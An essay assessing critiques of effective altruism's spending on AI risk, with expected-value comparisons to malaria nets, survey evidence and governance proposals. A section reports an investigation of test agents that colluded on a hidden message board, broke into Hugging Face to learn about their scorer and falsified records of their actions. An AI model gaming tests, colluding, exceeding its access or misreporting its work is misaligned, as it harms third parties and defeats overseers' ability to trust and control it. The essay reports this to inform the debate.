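The power of funders does affect how far we should trust researchers' warnings about AI. Most of us can't assess the technical arguments and have to rely on what researchers think. If a few funders choose which researchers have careers, agreement among those researchers is weaker evidence than it looks. Their fears could still be true, but we should give more weight to people who share them without having come up through EA. Yoshua Bengio's view counts for more because, by Gebru's own account, he never belonged to the TESCREAL world.

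MacAskill now sounds closer to the op-ed. He told Mounk that introducing Bankman-Fried to EA was "a matter of great shame". He concluded that we should never trust a good person to act well with a lot of power, and should build institutions with oversight and checks and balances, which he noted the crypto world lacked. Private foundations also have few of these, and if MacAskill applied his rule to them, he would arrive at something like Táíwò and Stein's complaint.

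His policy proposals, however, fit poorly with what Táíwò and Stein call a "tech and capital-friendly research agenda". He wants a system that can track advanced chips worldwide and disable smuggled ones, which could allow the United States and China to agree to slow AI down. He suggests that governments require companies to keep their models' written reasoning understandable to humans. He also worries that a chief executive could plant a back door in a model.

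### The argument from people alive today

MacAskill gave Mounk two reasons to work on global catastrophes. One concerns future generations. The other is that so few people work on these dangers that, on a reasonable guess, the benefit to people already alive "may rival bed nets". Chappell cites a paper by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that reaches a similar conclusion. If they are right, a donor can reject longtermism and still support work on AI risk.

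A rough calculation, which none of these writers proposes, illustrates how small an effect would be enough. It starts from GiveWell's figures for malaria nets and medication in 2021, as reported by MIT Technology Review: $187 million spent and 36,000 lives saved.

- The cost of saving a life is $187 million ÷ 36,000, or about $5,200.
- At that price, the $80 million that Open Philanthropy spent on AI risk would have saved about 15,400 lives.
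- An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill eight billion people. To save 15,400 lives in expectation, the money would have to lower the chance of this by 15,400 ÷ 8 billion, or about two in a million.

The cost per life agrees with the averages that GiveWell (2021) published for that year's grants, $5,500 for nets and $5,000 for preventive medicine.

If the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone is 1%, the $80 million would have to remove only about 0.02% of the danger to match nets. If the chance is one in ten thousand, it would have to remove about 2%. The AI money would be certain to do worse than nets only if the risk were below two in a million. Táíwò and Stein's remark about a robot apocalypse falls far short of showing that. If Gebru could show that the danger doesn't exist, as she believes, that would settle the matter.

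With eight billion lives at stake, an error by a factor of ten or a hundred could reverse the answer here, though not in Bostrom's calculation. Evidence about AI and about particular grants therefore matters again.

Nobody can observe a change of two in a million in the chance of something that has never happened. It is hard even to know whether a grant lowers the risk or raises it. Suppose the $80 million has a 51% chance of lowering the risk by one in ten thousand, and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount, perhaps by helping companies build powerful systems sooner. The expected reduction is (0.51 − 0.49) × 0.0001, or two in a million. If the percentages were reversed, the expected result would be about 16,000 more deaths. No grant-maker has evidence that could distinguish a 51% chance from a 49% chance.

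A defender can reply that a competent grant-maker should do better than a near coin toss, and that some work, such as testing models for deception, is unlikely to backfire. Both claims may be true, but the defender has to argue for them grant by grant. MacAskill admits that a donor who switches from funding bed nets to preventing catastrophes is "no longer looking under the streetlight for reliable evidence".

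The sum also leaves out age. Many of the people saved by nets are young children, who have more years to lose than the average person. If a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, the required reduction in risk would rise to about two in a hundred thousand. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for AI spending, as would using the cost of saving the next life, which is usually higher than the average. GiveWell estimated that one malaria grant in Burkina Faso would save a life for every $2,000 and another in Chad for every $8,000. At $8,000 per life, $80 million would save 10,000 lives, and AI spending would need to lower the risk by only 1.25 in a million to match that.

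### Malaria and AI in the same budget

The op-ed compared Open Philanthropy's total spending on AI risk with its support for one malaria charity. GiveWell's review of 2021 shows how much the foundation gave to malaria work on GiveWell's recommendation between February 2021 and January 2022.

| Programme | From Open Philanthropy | From all donors |
|---|---|---|
| Mosquito nets | $30.3 million | $119.7 million |
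| Preventive medicine | $48.0 million | $115.7 million |
| Malaria vaccine | $5.0 million | $5.0 million |
| Total | $83.3 million | $240.3 million |

The total is higher than $187 million, probably because GiveWell's estimates of lives saved exclude donations it can't tie to a specific grant. Open Philanthropy's exact share of the $187 million is therefore uncertain, but the organization clearly gave about as much for malaria as for AI risk.

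According to the same review, Open Philanthropy gave nothing to the Against Malaria Foundation in those twelve months, and the $30.3 million for nets went to Malaria Consortium. Táíwò and Stein may have confused the two charities or counted an earlier grant. *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities* (Berger, 2021) mentions $30 million that Open Philanthropy allocated around January, just before GiveWell's year began.

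Either way, the comparison made the foundation look more indifferent to malaria than it was. But malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, and a reader who doubts that AI could cause a catastrophe will find equal spending on the two nearly as strange as unequal spending.

Another $80 million for nets might not have bought any that year. Berger reports that GiveWell planned to carry about $110 million into 2022 because it expected to find much better uses for it later. But money held for later can still save lives. GiveWell recently announced its largest grant to date, $276 million to the Against Malaria Foundation for 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 2027 to 2029. It expects the nets to prevent roughly 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 per death prevented. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is paying part of the cost.

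The foundation's plans also show how much depends on its own decisions. Berger announced a tentative $500 million a year for GiveWell's recommendations in 2022 and 2023, but Chappell gives the 2022 amount as $350 million, which was still more than the year before. The families who would have slept under the nets had no say in either amount.

Chappell argues that EA's political opponents "have very likely caused the deaths of a great many children". If a critic talks one person out of a career that would have sent an extra $50,000 a year to GiveWell's top charities, he holds the critic causally responsible for about ten deaths a year. This argument has little force against Táíwò and Stein, who wanted more money to go to fighting malaria. It is also awkward for anyone defending grants on AI, because by the same reasoning a donor who moved $80 million from malaria nets to AI research would be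 responsible for about 15,400 deaths unless the research worked.

### Adding future people

MacAskill also argues that an irrecoverable catastrophe would harm every later generation. Chappell defends concern for those generations without relying on total utilitarianism, which treats creating a happy life as interchangeable with improving an existing one. On his more moderate view, happy lives make the world better, but people who already exist have a stronger claim on us. Each possible future person gives us only a weak reason to prevent extinction, but there could be enough of them for these reasons to add up to a strong one.

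Chappell argues that denying value to extra happy lives is worse than counting them. It would mean that a utopia is no better than a lifeless rock, and that a good enough party for the living could make up for the loss of all future generations. Some people fear that if extra lives count, a huge population with barely good lives could outweigh a smaller one that flourishes. Chappell replies that the same puzzle arises within a single life, where nobody denies that additional good moments can be worth having.

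Crary would call the question meaningless, but most readers will probably feel that they understand it, and if they do, Chappell's examples are hard to reject. Táíwò can accept them too, since he already thinks that future people have claims on us. Chappell also leaves open whether longtermists should work on particular risks, on research into what the risks are, or on general progress that would equip later generations to cope. A reader could therefore accept his whole argument about future people without giving anything to AI research.

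### Guilt by association

Chappell suspects that some people reject longtermism because Elon Musk endorses it. He replies that Hitler's vegetarianism gives us no reason to torture animals. Chappell is not writing about TESCREAL, but his reply applies wherever Torres and Gebru use a movement's origins to discredit what its members believe now. It doesn't answer their whole thesis, because they also claim that these movements share a vision of the future, which is a claim about the beliefs themselves.

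MacAskill's own views offer some support to both sides. Unlike Musk, he rejects the case for a backup civilisation on Mars. He told Mounk that the arguments for one were "very bad", since a refuge on the seabed, underground or in Antarctica would be cheaper and better, and that he knew of no effective altruist who thought settling Mars should be a priority. But he also expects most beings in the long-term future to be digital, and finds it plausible that a wonderful future would have biological humans on Earth and an AI civilisation among the stars. Torres has attributed this sort of vision to longtermists for years.

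MacAskill doesn't want just any AI to settle space, because he thinks one that had taken power by force would probably care about something worthless, such as completing endless software tasks. People who find his digital future repellent can agree, and they have another reason to keep AI under human control.

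## What the evidence says on the disputed points

### Do warnings about extinction crowd out present harms?

Some critics go further than Gebru's complaint about Hinton and claim that attention to existential risk from AI draws concern, money or regulation away from the harms AI does now. The journal Nature titled a 2023 editorial "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Most people who took sides on this claim that year offered no evidence.

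Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the part of the claim that concerns public opinion. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, all from the United States except 1,500 Britons in the second study. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

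The table gives the main effects of reading the headlines about existential risk. The P-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and some would have looked true by chance.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
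| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not reliably make people worry less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which participants in every group thought more likely than extinction. One result fits the distraction claim. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for significance. The third study, which was larger and used the same question, found a small rise, so the drop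 may have been chance.

The article's title claims more than these numbers show. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post by a defender of the concern about extinction, goes too far when it concludes from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Participants could rate every danger ten out of ten, but legislatures and foundations have to divide limited time and money among them. Participants also read five headlines once, whereas the critics are complaining about years of coverage.

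Some grants allow a rough check on whether attention to extinction risk took money from work on AI's present harms. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR, Gebru's institute, $1 million over three years in 2021. In August 2023, a few months after extinction became front-page news, it gave DAIR another $1.1 million over two years. Its support for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. DAIR and the League clearly did not lose their funding, though they might have received more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

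AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) cites the $336 million that Open Philanthropy has directed to research on aligning AI with human intentions. This is a large imbalance, but it is evidence of diversion only if the money would otherwise have gone to groups like DAIR, and Open Philanthropy's donors had shown little sign of wanting to fund such groups.

They did pay for malaria nets, so the case for crowding out is stronger here. According to Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), the foundation made about $840 million in grants in 2025. Nearly $490 million (58%) went to long-term and existential risk, overwhelmingly AI safety, and about $150 million (18%) went to global health and development. AI's share was at most a fifth in 2021, so the foundation has come to resemble Táíwò and Stein's description of it. According to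 an insider's post, *The soul of EA is in trouble*, many of the movement's members now identify only as people working on AI safety.

The record on policy is mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers replied that national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to handle present harms. President Trump, who favoured fewer rules on AI, revoked Biden's order in January 2025, ending its provisions on both bias and catastrophic risks.

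### Is an AI catastrophe still a remote speculation?

Táíwò and Stein published their line about a "robot apocalypse" in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the break-in for METR, which evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

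OpenAI was testing how well the agents could exploit software flaws and meant each to work alone. Some had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. While looking for a way to cheat, these agents noticed traces of others in a shared system and set up a message board there. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained them. Most joined the attack to learn more about the scorer. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, an agent had faked part of the record of its own actions.

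People who worry about losing control of AI have long predicted that capable systems would pursue a goal by unauthorised means, and would cooperate and conceal evidence if that helped. This prediction is one step in the argument for AI risk, and such behaviour is no longer hypothetical. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

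But the agents were trying to pass a test. The investigators did not find that the agents were trying to seize power or hurt anyone, and the attack wound down after many of their runs ended. It would take several more steps to get from this attack to human extinction, and the report does not estimate how likely those steps are.

Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expected that by early 2027 agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. The 50% refers to how far the behaviour had moved, not to the probability of takeover. Cotra also belongs to the community whose independence Táíwò and Stein questioned. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025)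 lists her report on when to expect transformative AI among the research produced by Carlsmith's team at Open Philanthropy. Her forecast is therefore weaker evidence than the transcripts, since the agents' messages would be just as alarming if a critic of EA had read them.

The investigation had limits too. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential information from their report, though they say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They relied on AI tools, which were often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. They also admit they knew their findings might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. Evaluators who need a company's permission to investigate depend on that company much as a charity depends on its donor's approval.

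Gebru could read the same events as support for her own view. Hundreds of agents attacked another company because they were trying to defeat a check that OpenAI had never set up, which is how one would expect "faulty, unreliable systems" to behave. But the mistake did not stop them from breaking in.

Estimates of the probability of extinction are only guesses about something without precedent. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction. Still, 5% is about 25,000 times two in a million, the risk below which AI grants would certainly do worse than malaria nets.

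### Whose interests does the concern serve?

Táíwò and Stein argued that fear of a distant AI catastrophe suited EA's billionaire donors. By 2026 some people who shared that fear were making a similar argument about the AI companies. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Torres had predicted that the IPO would enrich EA. Shultz says that it has made billionaires and multimillionaires of many employees who are effective altruists or sympathise with the movement (*With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, 2026). People also move between EA's main funder and Anthropic, as Carlsmith did in November 2025.

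On the day of the flotation, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. In September, Hendrycks (2026) had warned in *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians at these companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. Hendrycks's view is close to Torres's, but he runs the Center for AI Safety, which exists to reduce the danger that Gebru considers imaginary.

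Hendrycks's organisation also led *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which appeared the day before the flotation. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". The signatories include Torres, Machine Intelligence Research Institute president Nate Soares, the environmentalist Bill McKibben and Guillaume Verdon, who champions faster AI development. These four disagree about almost everything else, including whether advanced AI is dangerous.

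The statement also says that Anthropic has lobbied for "self-serving regulation". A draft bill by the company, leaked in 2026, gives this claim some support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, found the bill stronger than a rival federal proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He was not sure that it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. He also praises the company for costly stands and a relatively strong safety culture.

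These writers think the danger is real and that the industry's influence makes it worse. Their account of how money distorts judgement may be better than the op-ed's. Someone with Anthropic shares has a reason to believe that the danger is manageable and that a careful company should manage it, but no obvious reason to exaggerate the chance of extinction, since doing so could lead to strict regulation. If donors and employees have distorted the movement's thinking, the effect would probably show in its proposals, especially in any reluctance to say that the companies should stop.

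Jacobin also points out that methods developed to make AI safer, such as training it on human feedback, have made it more capable and more profitable. A grant for safety research can therefore help the industry, whatever the donor intended. Jacobin is less convincing when it cites Anthropic's valuation to show that AI safety is no longer neglected, because investors are paying for a share of future profits, and most of the company's earnings will come from selling AI.

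The US government has been attacking EA for the opposite reason. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" in September, and that a senior Pentagon official called the movement's ideology "dangerous". The administration wants to avoid regulation because it fears losing ground to China and hurting the stock market. Nolan and Forlini describe the attacks as a way of discrediting public anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation.

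Parts of this campaign sound like the left's critique. Sankar (2026), in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, writes that overlapping institutions and fortunes are fighting over the future and agree only that "you should not be in control of it". He compares effective altruists to Lenin's vanguard. Táíwò also objects to a small group deciding for everyone. But he wants the public to have more control over powerful institutions, while Sankar objects to limits on access to AI. A critic who uses the capture argument to dismiss all warnings about AI could help the companies that Gebru wants governments to restrain.

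Some politicians on the left have accepted the warnings. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote in April 2026 that AI threatens jobs, equality, democracy and perhaps the human race. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quotes Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, who wants to "pump the brakes" until there are mandatory safeguards and a testing regime.

### Who should decide?

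Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp raised this question from inside the field a year before the op-ed. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they criticised what they called the techno-utopian approach to existential risk, which combines transhumanism, longtermism and a utilitarian wish for as many happy lives as possible. On this approach, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it survives but never reaches a technologically advanced future. The definition thus assumes a view of which future is worth having, one that most people have never endorsed. Cremer and Kemp also worried that leaders could use such enormous stakes to justify dangerous emergency measures.

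In "Democratising Risk", Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp wanted researchers to study how humanity might die out separately from the question of what it should become. They also wanted a more diverse field and democratic control over its policy recommendations. Neither thought the risks were imaginary. Cremer later said that some colleagues had urged them not to publish, partly for fear of losing EA funding. This is more specific evidence of donors' influence than anything in the op-ed, though it concerns only what people feared donors would do.

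EA's membership gives some support to the complaint about representation. Nolan and Forlini cite a 2024 survey in which 69% of members were male and 75% white, with an average age of 32.

Participatory funding would apply the democratic principle to grants. A foundation could set aside a budget, let a panel of affected people read the applications, and promise beforehand to fund whatever the panel chose. That promise distinguishes participatory funding from the cosmetic consultation Táíwò warns about. The panel might lack technical knowledge, but expert witnesses could help with that. Whoever selects the members could also gain control of the panel, though drawing members by lot would reduce that risk.

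No large EA funder appears to have tried this with a substantial budget. The nearest precedent is a survey that predates Cremer and Kemp's paper. In 2019 the research organisation IDinsight asked people in poor communities in Ghana and Kenya, on GiveWell's behalf, how they would weigh saving lives against raising incomes. Respondents put a higher value on saving lives, especially young children's, than GiveWell had assumed. GiveWell used their answers in its calculations, but respondents did not control any money. The Effective Altruism Forum has since let its users vote on how to divide a small donation fund, but most of those voters are effective altruists.

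Polls give some idea of what the wider American public would want, and they suggest that concern about AI risk is not limited to technology billionaires and their philosophers. In a Politico poll that Nolan and Forlini cite, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) puts the share who hold that view at 64%.

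However, we can't tell from people's fears what they would give up to reduce them. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June. Although 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Perhaps many of the 27% did not quite believe their answer, or thought voting wouldn't help. The poll also predates the attack on Hugging Face, so AI may rank higher now.

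Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children worked best. The researchers are campaigners who want the public to demand regulation, so they had a practical reason to find out which messages fail. Their result casts some doubt on the distraction claim, since a danger that moves people so little is unlikely to be distracting them from concerns about their jobs.

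If Americans set the priorities, they would probably choose binding safety rules, slower development and protection for workers and children. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that they want AI slowed but not stopped. These priorities are closer to Gebru's than to a longtermist foundation's, except that fear of extinction would be one of the reasons for them. Nothing in the polls suggests that people would choose to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on either alignment research or malaria nets.

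Americans are also only about 4% of the people an AI catastrophe would affect. It is fairly clear who should sit on a panel about malaria, but everyone has a claim to a seat on one about extinction, including future generations, who cannot take part. Families in malarial districts have a stake in both problems, and none of these polls measured how they would divide a budget between them. They might well put bed nets first, but if they shared the Americans' fears, participatory funding would give the "robot apocalypse" more weight than Táíwò and Stein did.
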